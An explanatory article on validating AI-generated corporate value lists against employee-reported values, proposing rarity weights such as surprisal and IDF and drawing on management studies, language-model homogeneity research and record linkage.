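# Rarity-weighted agreement between AI-generated company values and the values employees report

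## Why a generic list of values can match almost any company

An organisation's values are the principles, such as integrity, teamwork, safety or frugality, that it claims or its members recognise as guides to how people there should act. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can list such values for a named organisation in seconds. Rarity-weighted agreement measures how well that list matches the values employees report, giving more credit for a match on a value that few organisations hold than for a match on one that most hold. No published study appears to have applied such weights to this comparison, so much of the evidence is by analogy from related fields.

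The list needs to be judged when somebody uses it, for example when an employer pastes it into an AI assistant's instructions or checks the assistant's writing against it. Researchers already test AI systems against the rules of particular organisations. In *COMPASS* (2026), seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of the adversarial requests that an organisation's own policy prohibited. Such a test takes the policy as given, but a list of values may itself be wrong, because a model may have written it.

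For an example of how a model comes to write such a standard, take the work of three Microsoft researchers, Mittal, Hari Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025), in *PROTECT*. They prompted the model GPT-4 with value systems from psychology, with value categories from AI-safety datasets and with the settings of a corporate data-protection product, and they also asked it for values from its own general knowledge. They then grouped the resulting definitions by similarity into 21 clusters. GPT-4 gave each cluster a name: integrity, compliance, innovation, accountability, teamwork, respect, transparency and fourteen more. When the researchers surveyed people in managerial and leadership roles, 93% affirmed that all the values were important, and the same share judged the list complete. (The 93%, and the 86% who saw no redundancy in the list, would fit a panel as small as 14 people, though larger panels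 fit too.)

The prompts had asked for a general taxonomy that any organisation could apply, so broad approval is roughly what the researchers were aiming for. That approval isn't evidence about any one company, because managers at a bank and managers at a hospital could both approve of all 21 values.

### Official, reported and generated values

Official values are the ones an organisation publishes about itself, usually on its website. Reported values are the ones employees say their organisation actually holds, in surveys, interviews or reviews. The generated list is the set of values a language model writes for one organisation. Validation here means comparing the generated list with the reported values. That comparison doesn't include the official values, but they have probably shaped the generated list, since the company's website may well have been in the model's training data or search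 results.

A match occurs when a value on the generated list and a reported value count as the same under a label scheme, meaning the rules that decide which wordings name the same value. Most schemes would treat "teamwork" and "collaboration" as one. With the matches in hand, three simple measures are available:

- Precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the generated list. It gives the share of the list that employees confirm.
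- Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of reported values. It gives the share of what employees report that the list recovers.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct values in the two sets together. It falls when either set contains a lot that the other lacks.

Suppose employees report five values: integrity, teamwork, frugality, candour and speed. A model writes integrity, teamwork, respect and innovation. Two values match, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/5 = 0.40 and Jaccard overlap is 2/7, or about 0.29.

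Suppose a second model writes frugality, candour, safety and quality. This list also has two matches, and all three scores are the same as before. Yet someone who had never heard of the company could have written the first list, but would have been unlikely to guess frugality and candour. The unweighted measures don't reflect this difference because they count every match as one.

### What four common words can score

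*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020) examined nearly 700 large companies, more than 80% of which published official values on their websites. Lists most often had five values, but some companies put several values into one item. For example, JP Morgan Chase's principles include "a commitment to integrity, fairness, and responsibility", which the researchers counted as three. After they split such items, the average company had seven values.

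Among companies with official values, 62 distinct values were each listed by at least 1%. Integrity was the most common, at 65%, followed by collaboration at 53%, customer focus at 48% and respect at 35%. No other value was listed by more than a third of companies, and many were listed by fewer than 10%. No value was universal, partly because companies in different industries profess different values.

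Take the top four as a generic list, that is, a fixed list of common values that someone writes without knowledge of the organisation. Hold it against the official list of a company picked at random. If the four percentages describe companies that publish values, the expected precision is their mean:

(65 + 53 + 48 + 35) / 4 = 50.25%

So about two of the four values would match on average. This average does not depend on whether companies that choose integrity also tend to choose respect, but the spread around it does. If companies chose each value independently, about 70% of them would match at least two of the four, and only about 6% would match none. Companies surely do not choose values independently, so these two percentages are rough.

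The generic list scores lower on recall. Against an official list of the average length, seven, two matches give a recall of 2/7 (0.29) and a Jaccard overlap of 2/9 (0.22). Still, a finding that employees confirmed half of the model's values would look respectable in a validation report, even though a fixed list of four generic values would do as well against official lists.

A writer who knows nothing about the company has good reason to list common values. Four rare values, each held by fewer than 10% of companies, would produce fewer than 0.4 matches on average. Unweighted precision therefore tends to be higher for generic lists than for specific ones, unless the specific ones are based on knowledge of the company.

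The result also holds in a second, smaller sample. *Do Corporate Values Matter?* (Rudin, 2016) cites a survey by Edward Conlon of the University of Notre Dame, who counted the stated values of 150 multinational corporations. Integrity appeared at 111 of them, concern for customers at 62, respect for all at 58 and teamwork at 49. A generic list of those four would have an expected precision of about 47%. Conlon counted "respect for employees" (45 companies) separately from "respect for all", and merging the two would raise the figure a little. Both counts are some years old, and the percentages may have changed since.

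Some companies publish values that are already generic. The MIT Sloan Management Review article gives the example of McKesson, a pharmaceutical supplier, whose core values were integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability. It notes that the same five could serve an airline, a grocery store or a bank. Three of them (integrity, respect and accountability) are also among the 21 values that GPT-4 wrote for Mittal and colleagues. GPT-4's list therefore has a recall of 60% for McKesson, even though it wasn't written for McKesson. Its precision is only 3/21, or 14%, because the list is so long. Anyone who looked at recall alone would think GPT-4 had described McKesson fairly well.

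### Why official values cannot stand in for reported ones

All of these figures are about official lists. The same 2020 study gives a reason not to use those lists as the answer key, even though they are public and free, while a good employee survey costs money.

The study compared companies' official values with the Culture 500, an index that scores large companies on nine of the most commonly cited values. The index draws on reviews that employees write about their employers on the website Glassdoor, and the comparison used more than 1.2 million of them. Of the 531 organisations in the 2019 index, 444 had official value statements.

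The researchers measured how strongly each company emphasised a value by dividing one by the number of values on its list. Innovation therefore counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. A value missing from the list counted for zero. To score how employees saw each value at a company, they divided the number of reviews that discussed the value positively by the number that mentioned it at all. They ranked companies within each of 33 industries, to keep differences between sectors out of the result, then correlated the official rankings with the employee rankings.

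All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. The paper's conclusion that there is no correlation between the values a company emphasises and how well its employees think it lives up to them is slightly too strong, since its notes give p-values below 0.01 for agility and innovation and below 0.05 for respect. But with about 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough for a p-value below 0.01, so "very weak" seems the right description.

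The study's review score measures how favourably employees speak of a value, but a validator needs to know which values employees would name. A company whose reviewers rarely mention integrity can still score 100% on it if the few who do are pleased. The nine values are also all common, so the comparison doesn't cover rarer ones. The study does show that a value's place on the website is a very poor guide to employees' experience of it. If a generated list agrees with the website, the model has probably learned the website's content, which leaves open whether employees would recognise the list.

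Other evidence on the gap is limited and mixed. Conlon also ran an exploratory survey of Notre Dame MBA alumni, which Rudin summarises. While 70% said their employer had a formal values statement, 27% could not recall any of the values in it. Yet most of those with a statement felt it corresponded strongly to what mattered to the firm's managers and owners. In an experiment within the survey, including a value in a statement did not by itself change respondents' decisions. A value had more effect when people often discussed it with their boss or when it was part of performance evaluations.

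A more recent survey is less favorable to employers. Resume Now, which sells a résumé-building service, polled 1,000 US workers in May 2025. According to HRO Today's *Workplace Values Misaligned with Leadership Behavior*, 86% said their company communicates its values clearly, and 44% felt that it consistently upholds them. The poll deserves little weight on its own because a vendor ran it.

*Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2023) used generative AI to extract views of company culture from analyst reports, earnings calls and employee reviews. It found that financial analysts' views differed systematically from those of executives and employees. A generated list that draws heavily on what outsiders write about a company could reflect the outsiders' view of it.

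The 50.25% figure above applies to official lists and may not hold for the values employees report. Employees might name teamwork far more often than companies do, and integrity far less. A generic list could then match employees' reported values better or worse than it matches the values on company websites, and only a count of reported values across many organisations can show which.

### How alike language models' answers are

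This matters mainly if language models often write generic lists. There is decent evidence that models give similar answers to open-ended requests, but nobody in this literature has tested company value lists directly.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study and won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended queries, 50 times each. They converted every answer into a vector representing its meaning and computed the similarity of pairs of vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and unrelated texts score near 0. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the example that is probably closest to a corporate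 values statement, two models from the Qwen family returned the same motto word for word when asked for one for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help.

The numbers overstate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two answers to one prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. They measured the similarity of such pairs, for example a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median was about 0.7, and 20–32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that their comparison with answers to unrelated prompts only shows the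 scale of the measure and is not a matched baseline.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids the dispute about similarity scores by asking models for single words and counting exact repeats. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

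Virtue, the category closest to company values, was among the least concentrated. Models asked to name a virtue chose honesty most often, but it made up only 23% of the answers. This makes it less certain that models will all write the same values. However, a one-word question captures only a first choice, and lists of five or seven values can overlap heavily even if their first items differ. Parikh also found that models that avoid the most common answer mostly give the same second one. Among condiments other than ketchup, for example, mustard took 91% of the answers. It is not clear whether virtues follow this pattern.

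*Value Portrait* (2025) examines the values that 44 models express and finds similar orientations in most of them, with benevolence, security and self-direction at the top. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), notes that larger and more heavily aligned models (those with more training towards approved behaviour) generally score higher on socially desirable traits. These leanings may not carry over to a model's description of a company. If they do, the description would probably favour admirable, widely shared values over the awkward or peculiar ones that employees sometimes report.

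These studies also differ from the case of value lists because they mostly repeat one prompt and measure how much the answers vary. For value lists, the concern is how much the answers vary when the same request names a bank and then a game studio. A model could return an identical list for the bank every time and still describe the bank accurately, but it is a problem if the game studio gets that list too. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of only 0.1–0.2, so models do respond to what a prompt contains. However, those prompts had nothing in common, whereas two requests for company values may differ only in the company's name.

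A more detailed request probably makes the list less generic. *IDEAFix* (2026), which evaluated prompts meant to push models towards creative ideas, found that specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, though different models still produced similar solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 0.48 to about 0.35 of the answers they could classify, with no clear rise in the number of distinct ideas. A model given internal documents or employee interviews may therefore write a more specific list than one given only a company name, but how specific has to be measured for each list.

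Two companies' lists can correctly share a value. If employees at both the bank and the game studio say that integrity matters there, both lists should include it, and an AI assistant at either company should act on it. But the shared value does little to distinguish the two companies. Suppose we were trying to identify one company among 700, and each value were as common in employees' reports as in the official counts. Learning that the company holds integrity would leave about 455 candidates, while learning that it holds a value found at 5% of companies would leave 35. Unweighted precision, recall and Jaccard overlap count matches on these two values equally. Rarity weights count the rarer match more, because they are meant to measure whether the generated list carries information about this organisation in particular.

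## Counting how common each value is

To give rarer matches more credit, a validator needs a table of each value's prevalence, p. Prevalence is the share of organisations in a chosen set, called the reference population, that have the value.

A common way to turn prevalence into a weight is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prevalence p. A value held by every organisation gets 0 bits, one held by half of them gets 1, and each further halving of prevalence adds another bit. Integrity, at 65% in the 2020 study, gets 0.62 bits, while a value at 5% gets 4.32.

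The formula is easy to apply once p is known, but p depends on whose values one counts, at which organisations and under which labels. Each of these choices can make a weight several times larger or smaller.

### Whose values to count

Official values are the easiest to count. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) covered the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between June and October 2011. A table of official values shows which ones are corporate boilerplate. If most companies publish a value, a match on it adds little to the agreement score.

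Companies publish only values that flatter them. In *Mapping Espoused Organizational Values*, Bourne, Jenkins and Parry (2017) collected the official values of 554 British and American organisations and found no sign of authority, reward or obedience, all of which earlier inventories of organisational values had included. They suggest that companies may reword obedience as compliance, and that some values members see in their organisation may never appear in its official statements. Counting only these official values gives obedience a prevalence of zero and therefore infinite surprisal, even if employees at half of all companies would report it.

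Some evidence also suggests that employees often don't recognise their organisation's official values. SHRM's *Overcoming the Four Most Common Mistakes in Culture Measurement* reports that employees at 28% of 631 organisations recognised none of them. The article's writer works for the Barrett Values Centre, which sells culture surveys and so has an interest in finding such gaps.

Counting the companies where employees report each value shows which values employees name nearly everywhere. These counts are the natural baseline for a match, because the answer key also consists of employee reports. If employees at 60% of companies name teamwork, a list that includes teamwork will match on that value at about 60% of companies, regardless of what its writer knows about them.

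Data on how common each value is are hard to get. *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), an earlier draft of the same study, uses employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Companies applied to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the sample towards companies with an interest in their employees. A prevalence table built from these surveys would describe employers of that kind.

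The remaining option is to count how often each value appears on the lists that the same model generates for other companies. Suppose a validator changes only the company name in the prompt and generates lists for 100 other companies. If innovation appears on 90 of the lists and frugality on 2, innovation gets 0.15 bits and frugality gets 5.64.

Counting how often each value appears in the model's own lists best identifies the values it would list regardless of the company, because the model, the prompt and the labels stay the same and only the organisation changes. The other two counts can miss a value that this particular model overuses. Suppose employees at only 10% of companies report innovation, but the model lists it for nearly every company. With a weight based on employee reports, the model would earn 3.32 bits for innovation at about one company in ten. With a weight based on the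 model's own lists, each of those matches would earn 0.15 bits.

There is indirect evidence that models have such habits. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reviews research suggesting that alignment training makes the values models express more uniform. It also notes that these values shift between model versions and families, so a validator would need a new count for each version, which takes only another hundred or so lists. If the prompt for the tested company includes internal documents, the prompts for the others should include similar documents. Otherwise, the count will show the effect of the documents as well as of the company.

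Counting values in the model's lists has drawbacks. If 90 of those 100 companies really do value innovation, the model's 90 correct answers add almost nothing to its score. Weights also differ between models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. And a value that employees report but the model never lists has a prevalence of zero, which makes it awkward to score what the list missed.

A validator who has the resources should probably keep two tables of how common each value is. One counts values in the model's lists for other companies, which shows which values the model tends to list regardless of the company. The other counts values in employee reports from other companies, which shows which of this company's reported values are unusual.

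### Which organisations to compare

In the 2020 study in MIT Sloan Management Review, every construction and engineering company with official values listed integrity, as did every health care services company. Fewer than 20% of internet companies did. If surprisal is measured within each industry, a match on integrity therefore adds 0 bits to the score for a construction company's list and more than 2.3 bits for an internet company's. If it is measured across all industries, a match adds 0.62 bits for either.

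An earlier count had the opposite result. In the 2011 draft, Guiso and colleagues found construction and real estate companies about 30 percentage points less likely than manufacturers to advertise integrity, after controlling for size, region and spending on research and advertising. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 13 points, and the two studies defined both the industry and integrity differently. Still, it would be unwise to estimate how common a value is in an industry from a single sample.

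The values of British companies differ by sector too. Oxford University's *The most prominent UK business values do not include humility or gratitude* reports a 2022 survey of 221 companies, in which collaboration was the most common value and integrity the second. Among the law firms surveyed, respect came second to collaboration, according to the Oxford Character Project's *The UK Law Values Report* (2023). Humility, hope and gratitude were the rarest values overall, and no finance or law firm mentioned them. A law firm whose employees report humility would therefore look very distinctive next to other law firms' official values, but nobody knows how often employees at those firms would report it too.

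Whether a value that is typical of an industry counts as distinctive depends on the reference population. Suppose 10% of all companies have safety as a value, but 80% of builders do. At a builder, safety gets 3.32 bits if the reference population is all companies and 0.32 bits if it is other builders. The 3-bit difference is credit that someone could get by knowing only that the company is a builder. In general, this credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the value's prevalence in the industry to its prevalence among all companies.

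Whether a list deserves that credit depends on what the validation is for. Like any shared value, safety belongs in the instructions of the builder's AI assistant, but it is weak evidence that the model has information specific to this builder. It makes sense to compute the score both ways and report both results. The same comparison works for generated lists. If a model lists safety for every builder and for no other company, its lists reflect the industry but not necessarily the individual company.

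Industry tables are small. Even 500 companies, spread evenly over the 2020 study's 33 industries, would leave only about 15 in each. In a group of 15, the rarest observable value has a surprisal of only 3.9 bits. Conglomerates also don't fit neatly into any one industry.

Industry also leaves much of the variation unexplained. The 2020 study reports significant differences between companies in the same industry. The 2011 draft reports that industry, size, location and research spending together accounted for only a small part of the differences in the values companies advertise. A broad reference population is therefore a reasonable default, with the industry comparison as a check.

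The date of the count also matters. Viney, Park and Brooks, writing for the UK's Financial Services Culture Board, compared finance firms in the Oxford survey with the previous survey of the sector, from 2015. They found that passion, courage and empathy had since entered the ten most common values. A validator who used the 2015 table today would treat all three as rarer than they are.

### How labels change the count

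Counting the companies that value integrity requires deciding whether to include those that list "ethics" or "honesty". Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales decided by looking at which words companies used together. They kept each company's wording and treated all the words it used to explain one value as a cluster. They started with integrity, the most frequent value, which almost 52% of companies listed. Companies most often paired it with "ethics", so the researchers merged the two.

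In this way, they grouped the 50 most frequent values into nine categories. They merged teamwork with collaboration. Accountability, the sixth most frequent value, appeared most often with integrity, so they grouped it with integrity and ethics. That category also included trust, honesty, responsibility, fairness, "do the right thing", transparency and ownership, and about 70% of the companies had at least one value in it.

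The innovation category is even broader. It covers innovation, creativity, excellence, improvement, passion, pride, leadership, growth, performance, efficiency and results, and it reached 80%. In the 2020 study, innovation was not among the top four values, so its share of companies cannot have exceeded a third.

| Label | Source | Prevalence | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "integrity" | Guiso and colleagues, 2011 data | almost 52% | 0.94 bits |
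| Integrity, merged category | Guiso and colleagues, 2011 data | about 70% | 0.51 bits |
| Integrity | MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020 | 65% | 0.62 bits |
| Innovation, merged category | Guiso and colleagues, 2011 data | about 80% | 0.32 bits |
| Innovation | MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020 | one-third at most | at least 1.58 bits |

A match on innovation gets about five times as much weight under the 2020 count as under the 2011 one. Some of that gap could be because one study covers the S&P 500 in 2011 and the other covers a larger set of companies nearly a decade later.

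The two studies also use different denominators. The 2020 percentages are shares of the companies that publish values, whereas Guiso and colleagues' summary table averages over all 500 companies, including the 15% that advertised no values. (The table also rounds to one decimal place, so "70%" could be anything from 65% to 75%.) If the 52% for the word "integrity" is also a share of all 500 companies, it is equivalent to about 61% of those that advertise values, which is close to the 65% of 2020. The same adjustment raises the innovation category to about 94%, which widens its gap with the 2020 figure. That gap is probably due mainly to the breadth of the category.

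Broad labels also produce more matches. Suppose a model writes transparency, growth and flexibility for a company whose employees report honesty, pride and safety. Under the nine categories, all three match, because transparency shares a category with honesty, growth with pride, and flexibility with safety. Most people would say the model got all three wrong.

Rarity weights reduce the problem a little. With prevalences of about 70%, 80% and 30% for the three categories, matches on all three are worth about 2.6 bits in total, slightly less than a single match on a value that 15% of companies have. This works only if the matching and the counting use the same labels. A validator who matched by category but used the prevalence of the word "integrity" alone would give a match 0.94 bits instead of the correct 0.51.

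Guiso and colleagues used the nine categories to study whether advertised values are associated with financial performance. A few broad categories suit that kind of analysis, but not a test of whether two lists contain the same values.

The study by Bourne and colleagues is a better model for this count. They collected values from the 2013 Fortune 500 in the US and, in the UK, the FTSE 100 companies, 50 large charities and 50 local authorities. They recorded only the headline wording of each value, not the explanation beneath it, because some organisations wrote no explanations and others made videos. They split compound statements, so "collaboration and growth" became two items. This produced 3,112 items, an average of 5.6 per organisation.

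Three coders then independently grouped synonyms under labels, using a dictionary and a thesaurus, so that "one team" and "working together" both became teamwork. To keep the labels consistent, they checked that each one could complete the phrase "we value...". They then compared their labels and settled differences by discussion. As the list developed, their first-round agreement was consistently 0.85. The final list had 85 labels, with separate ones for integrity, honesty, accountability, transparency and ethical practice. It also separated teamwork from collaboration, a distinction that may be too fine for most purposes.

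Agreement of 0.85 is good for a task with that many possible answers, but it would still leave several hundred of the 3,112 items in dispute at first. These disputes matter most for rare values. If one more organisation's item moves to a label that only two of the 554 have, the label's surprisal drops from 8.1 to 7.5 bits. The same change would barely affect the surprisal of integrity. The paper lists its labels but not how many organisations used each, so a validator can reuse the labels but has to count their prevalences.

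To test which labels people regard as similar, Bourne and colleagues also asked 53 part-time business students, all with at least five years' work experience, to sort the 85 labels into groups. Of the students, 73% put "care for the environment" with "sustainability", and none put it with "tenacity". A validator could use such results to choose which labels to merge, for example any two that most people group together. The threshold should be high, because the instructions suggested 15 to 25 groups, or about three to six labels in each, so people had to group values that were merely related.

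Integrity had no close neighbours in this exercise. It sits fairly near the centre of the researchers' map of the results, which means that people associated it with many different labels. Finance firms' own explanations of the word are just as varied. Viney and colleagues report that, among the firms that had integrity as a value, 27% explained it with the word honesty, 23% with openness, 18% with fairness or trust and 14% with customer service. There is a reasonable case for merging integrity with honesty, but many companies seem to mean something else by it. If the label scheme does merge them, computing the score without the merger as well would show whether the conclusion depends on it.

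### Closed surveys and free text

How employees report their values also affects the count. In a closed survey, they choose from a fixed list. Barrett's list has about 80 positive values and 20 negative ones, such as blame, bullying and empire building. In an open survey or an online review, employees use their own words and someone labels those words afterwards.

A closed survey needs no labelling, and every employee considers the same options. But the length of the list partly determines the prevalences. Suppose the list has 100 values, and each organisation's reported values are the ten that its employees choose most. The average prevalence across the list is then 10%, whichever values employees choose. With a list of 50, it would be 20%, and the rarity weight of a value with average prevalence would be one bit lower.

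The SHRM article recommends adding the company's own official values to Barrett's standard list. This helps a company find out whether employees recognise those values, but it can distort a prevalence table. If frugality isn't on the standard list and one company in 631 adds it, employees at the other 630 couldn't choose it. Frugality would appear to have a surprisal of 9.3 bits, all of which could be due to the questionnaire.

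Closed surveys that ask employees to rate statements are even less suitable. The Great Place to Work survey has 58 statements, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", which employees rate from 1 to 5. In their 2011 draft, Guiso and colleagues sorted 57 of them into the same nine categories as the website values. The average scores for the nine categories all fell between 3.98 and 4.23. Companies that scored well in one category also scored well in the others, so consistently that the researchers concluded they effectively had a single variable. Any cut-off for "having" a value would therefore pick out largely the same well-liked companies for every value.

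Free text lets employees raise values that nobody thought to put on a list, and it is closer in form to what a model writes. But it is hard to tell why employees leave a value out. They may not mention integrity because their company lacks it or because they take it for granted, so free text could make some very common values look rare.

Free text also needs a rule for when a value counts as the organisation's rather than one employee's. If a single mention is enough, a company with 5,000 reviews will seem to have nearly every value, and a company with 20 reviews only a few. Requiring a minimum share of respondents, say 10%, to mention a value is fairer.

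Whichever method the validator chooses, they should use it for both the tested company and the reference population. If only a closed survey is available, the model can choose the same number of values from the same list for the tested company and the others.

### A procedure for building the table

1. Fix the labels first. Decide which wordings count as the same value, and how to split compound statements, before comparing the generated list with the reported values. Someone who has already seen the near misses will be tempted to merge the labels that would turn them into matches.

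2. Apply the labels identically to the generated list, the reported values and every list in the reference population. At least two people should label the items independently, preferably without knowing which source an item came from, and record how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

3. Leave the tested organisation out of the count, along with any subsidiaries. This matters little for common values but a lot for rare ones. If a value occurs at the tested company and at one other in a population of 50, counting both gives a prevalence of 4% and a surprisal of 4.6 bits. Leaving the tested company out gives 1 in 49, or 5.6 bits.

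4. Record the number of organisations with each value, the total number counted and the date. A bare percentage hides whether the total includes organisations with no values at all, and it conceals small samples, in which the prevalence of a rare value is very uncertain. Even published totals can be unclear. The Oxford Character Project has put the number of finance firms in its UK survey at 40, while Viney and colleagues give 47. Bourne and colleagues report that 52 of their 200 UK organisations displayed no values, which should leave 148, but they counted the values of 152.

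## Turning commonness into a weight

Surprisal is one of several ways to turn a value's prevalence into a weight. Researchers in document search and record linkage have worked on nearly the same problem. In document search, some words in a query narrow down the results more than others. In record linkage, a shared rare surname is better evidence that two records describe the same person than a shared common one.

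### IDF and surprisal

The formula from document search is inverse document frequency, or IDF:

IDF = log(N / n)

There, N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain a given word. *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) proposed the underlying idea of judging how specific a word is by how many documents use it rather than by what it means. This suits values well, because we can count the organisations that have each value without having to argue about whether frugality is by nature more specific than integrity.

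In experiments on three document collections, Spärck Jones got considerably better search results by giving matches on rarer words more weight. The experiments also showed that good overall results require the frequent words. By analogy, a validator should probably give common values such as integrity a low weight in the comparison rather than delete them from both lists.

Surprisal, −log2 p, equals IDF in base 2 when p is the plain share n/N, with organisations in place of documents. Changing the base changes the unit but not the ratio between any two weights. With the official counts from the 2020 study, integrity gets 0.62 bits, collaboration 0.92, customer focus 1.06 and respect 1.51. A value at 5% of companies gets 4.32 bits, and one at 1% gets 6.64, nearly eleven times as much as integrity.

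Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added. If two values occur independently, the share of organisations with both is the product of their prevalences, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Matching one value found at 5% of organisations and another found at 1% therefore gives a total weight of 10.97 bits, which is also the surprisal of finding both at one organisation.

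Research on translation provides some evidence that such weights improve this kind of comparison. *Translation Memory Retrieval Methods* (Bloodgood and Strauss, 2015) compared six ways to search a bank of old translations for the one that would most help somebody translate a new sentence. One method picked the stored sentence that contained the largest share of the new sentence's words. Another used the same share but weighted each word by its IDF. Crowdworkers rated how helpful the picks were. The weighted method found the most helpful sentence among all six methods' picks in 200 of 400 Chinese cases, compared with 178 for the unweighted method. For French, the counts were 184 and 166 out of 300. These gains are modest, partly because the two methods made the same pick about two-thirds of the time.

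IDF and surprisal differ when p is not a raw share. For example, a statistical model might predict p from an organisation's industry and size. An estimate of p can also take similar cases into account. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* describes a smoothed weight of this kind, which depends on how many records are close to a given one as well as how many share its exact value. If 2% of companies list frugality and another 7% list thrift or cost-consciousness instead, counting all 9% would give frugality a weight of 3.47 bits instead of 5.64.

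A language model can also supply p, but the probability it assigns to each possible next word isn't a prevalence. The probabilities of all possible next items add up to 1, whereas the prevalences of all values add up to the average length of a list, which was seven in the 2020 study. If a model had a 10% chance of writing innovation at each of seven positions, and the positions were independent, innovation would appear on about 52% of its lists. The surprisal is 3.32 bits for a single position and 0.94 bits for the whole list, and a validator who compares whole lists needs the second figure. The simplest way to get it is to generate many lists and count how many include innovation.

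### How much evidence a match provides

People often justify IDF by saying that rare words carry more information. Robertson reviewed such arguments in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* (2004) and concluded that those from information theory are problematic. He found good justifications in the probabilistic model of search, which ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. A probabilistic argument also works for values, and it has the advantage of specifying what the weight is evidence for.

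Suppose employees report frugality, and consider two authors who might have written the generated list. The informed author knows something about this company and names a value that it truly holds with probability h. The generic author knows nothing about it and names the value with probability p, whatever the company. If the list contains frugality, the ratio of the two probabilities, h/p, measures how strongly that favours the informed author. Its logarithm is the weight of the match:

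log2(h / p) = −log2 p − log2(1 / h)

So the weight is the surprisal minus a constant that depends on how thorough the informed author is. If h is 1, the constant is zero and the weight equals the surprisal. If h is 0.8, each match loses 0.32 bits, which leaves 4.00 bits for a 5% value and 0.30 for integrity. Because h cannot exceed 1, a match's weight cannot exceed its surprisal.

If h is as low as 0.5, a match on integrity is worth −0.38 bits, so it counts in favour of the generic author. The arithmetic is correct, since the generic author names integrity 65% of the time and the informed one only 50%, but the assumption is odd, because somebody who knows half of a company's values can still guess at the rest. If they do, h is 0.5 + 0.5p, which is never less than p, so no weight can be negative. The weights are then 0.34 bits for integrity, 3.39 for a 5% value and 5.66 for a 1% value.

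A value that employees report but the list omits is also evidence. It adds log2((1 − h) / (1 − p)), which is negative whenever h is greater than p. With h at 0.8, omitting integrity subtracts 0.81 bits, and omitting a value with p at 0.05 subtracts 2.25 bits.

Take the company from the first section, where employees report integrity, teamwork, frugality, candour and speed. One model's list matched on the first two, the other's on frugality and candour, and both got the same unweighted scores. Let teamwork have the 53% prevalence of collaboration and let the last three values each have 5%. With h at 0.8, the evidence from the five reported values is:

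| Reported value | Prevalence | If the list has it | If the list omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 65% | +0.30 bits | −0.81 bits |
| Teamwork | 53% | +0.59 bits | −1.23 bits |
| Frugality, candour, speed (each) | 5% | +4.00 bits | −2.25 bits |

The first list totals −5.85 bits, or odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of a generic author. The second totals +3.71 bits, or about 13 to 1 in favour of an informed one. Setting h to 0.8 is arbitrary and rather generous, since each list recovers only two of the five values. With h at 0.4, each list still favours the same kind of author, with odds of about 9 to 1 for a generic author of the first and 88 to 1 for an informed author of the second.

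To get the probability that the author was informed, the validator multiplies these odds by the odds that held before anyone saw the list. If those earlier odds were even, the second list's 13 to 1 means a 93% chance that its author was informed. If only one list in ten normally has an informed author, the chance is about 59%.

### The same calculation in record linkage

Statisticians worked this out long ago for records about people. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the method to Howard Newcombe and colleagues, who in 1959 linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The records had no shared identification number, only surnames, initials, birthplaces and sometimes ages, any of which could be wrong. For each pair whose surnames sounded alike, a computer calculated how much more probable the agreements and disagreements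 were if the records belonged together than if they did not. It linked the pair if this ratio passed a threshold. The method found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

Fellegi and Sunter turned this into a general theory in 1969. In their notation, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong together, u is the probability that they agree if they don't, and the weight is log m − log u. For value lists, h replaces m and p replaces u. One of their two ways of estimating the probabilities uses the frequency of the specific value the records share, so two records with the first name Xander are more likely to belong together than two with the name John. In 1988, Winkler added a method for estimating m and u from the records themselves, without knowing in advance which pairs belong together. A validator with lists for several hundred companies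 might estimate h in a similar way, but one with a list for a single company would have to assume it.

Each value needs its own weight. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* suggests giving agreement on very common first names its own category, because otherwise those names raise u for every name and make all agreement on first names look weak. Common names also make up a larger share of the agreeing pairs than of the records, because the number of pairs grows with the product of the counts in the two files. The same is true of company values. If two companies chose their values independently, both would list integrity 42% of the time, but both would list a particular value held by 5% of companies only 0.25% of the time. Chance matches are overwhelmingly on common values, so a single average weight would mainly reflect those and undervalue a match on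 frugality.

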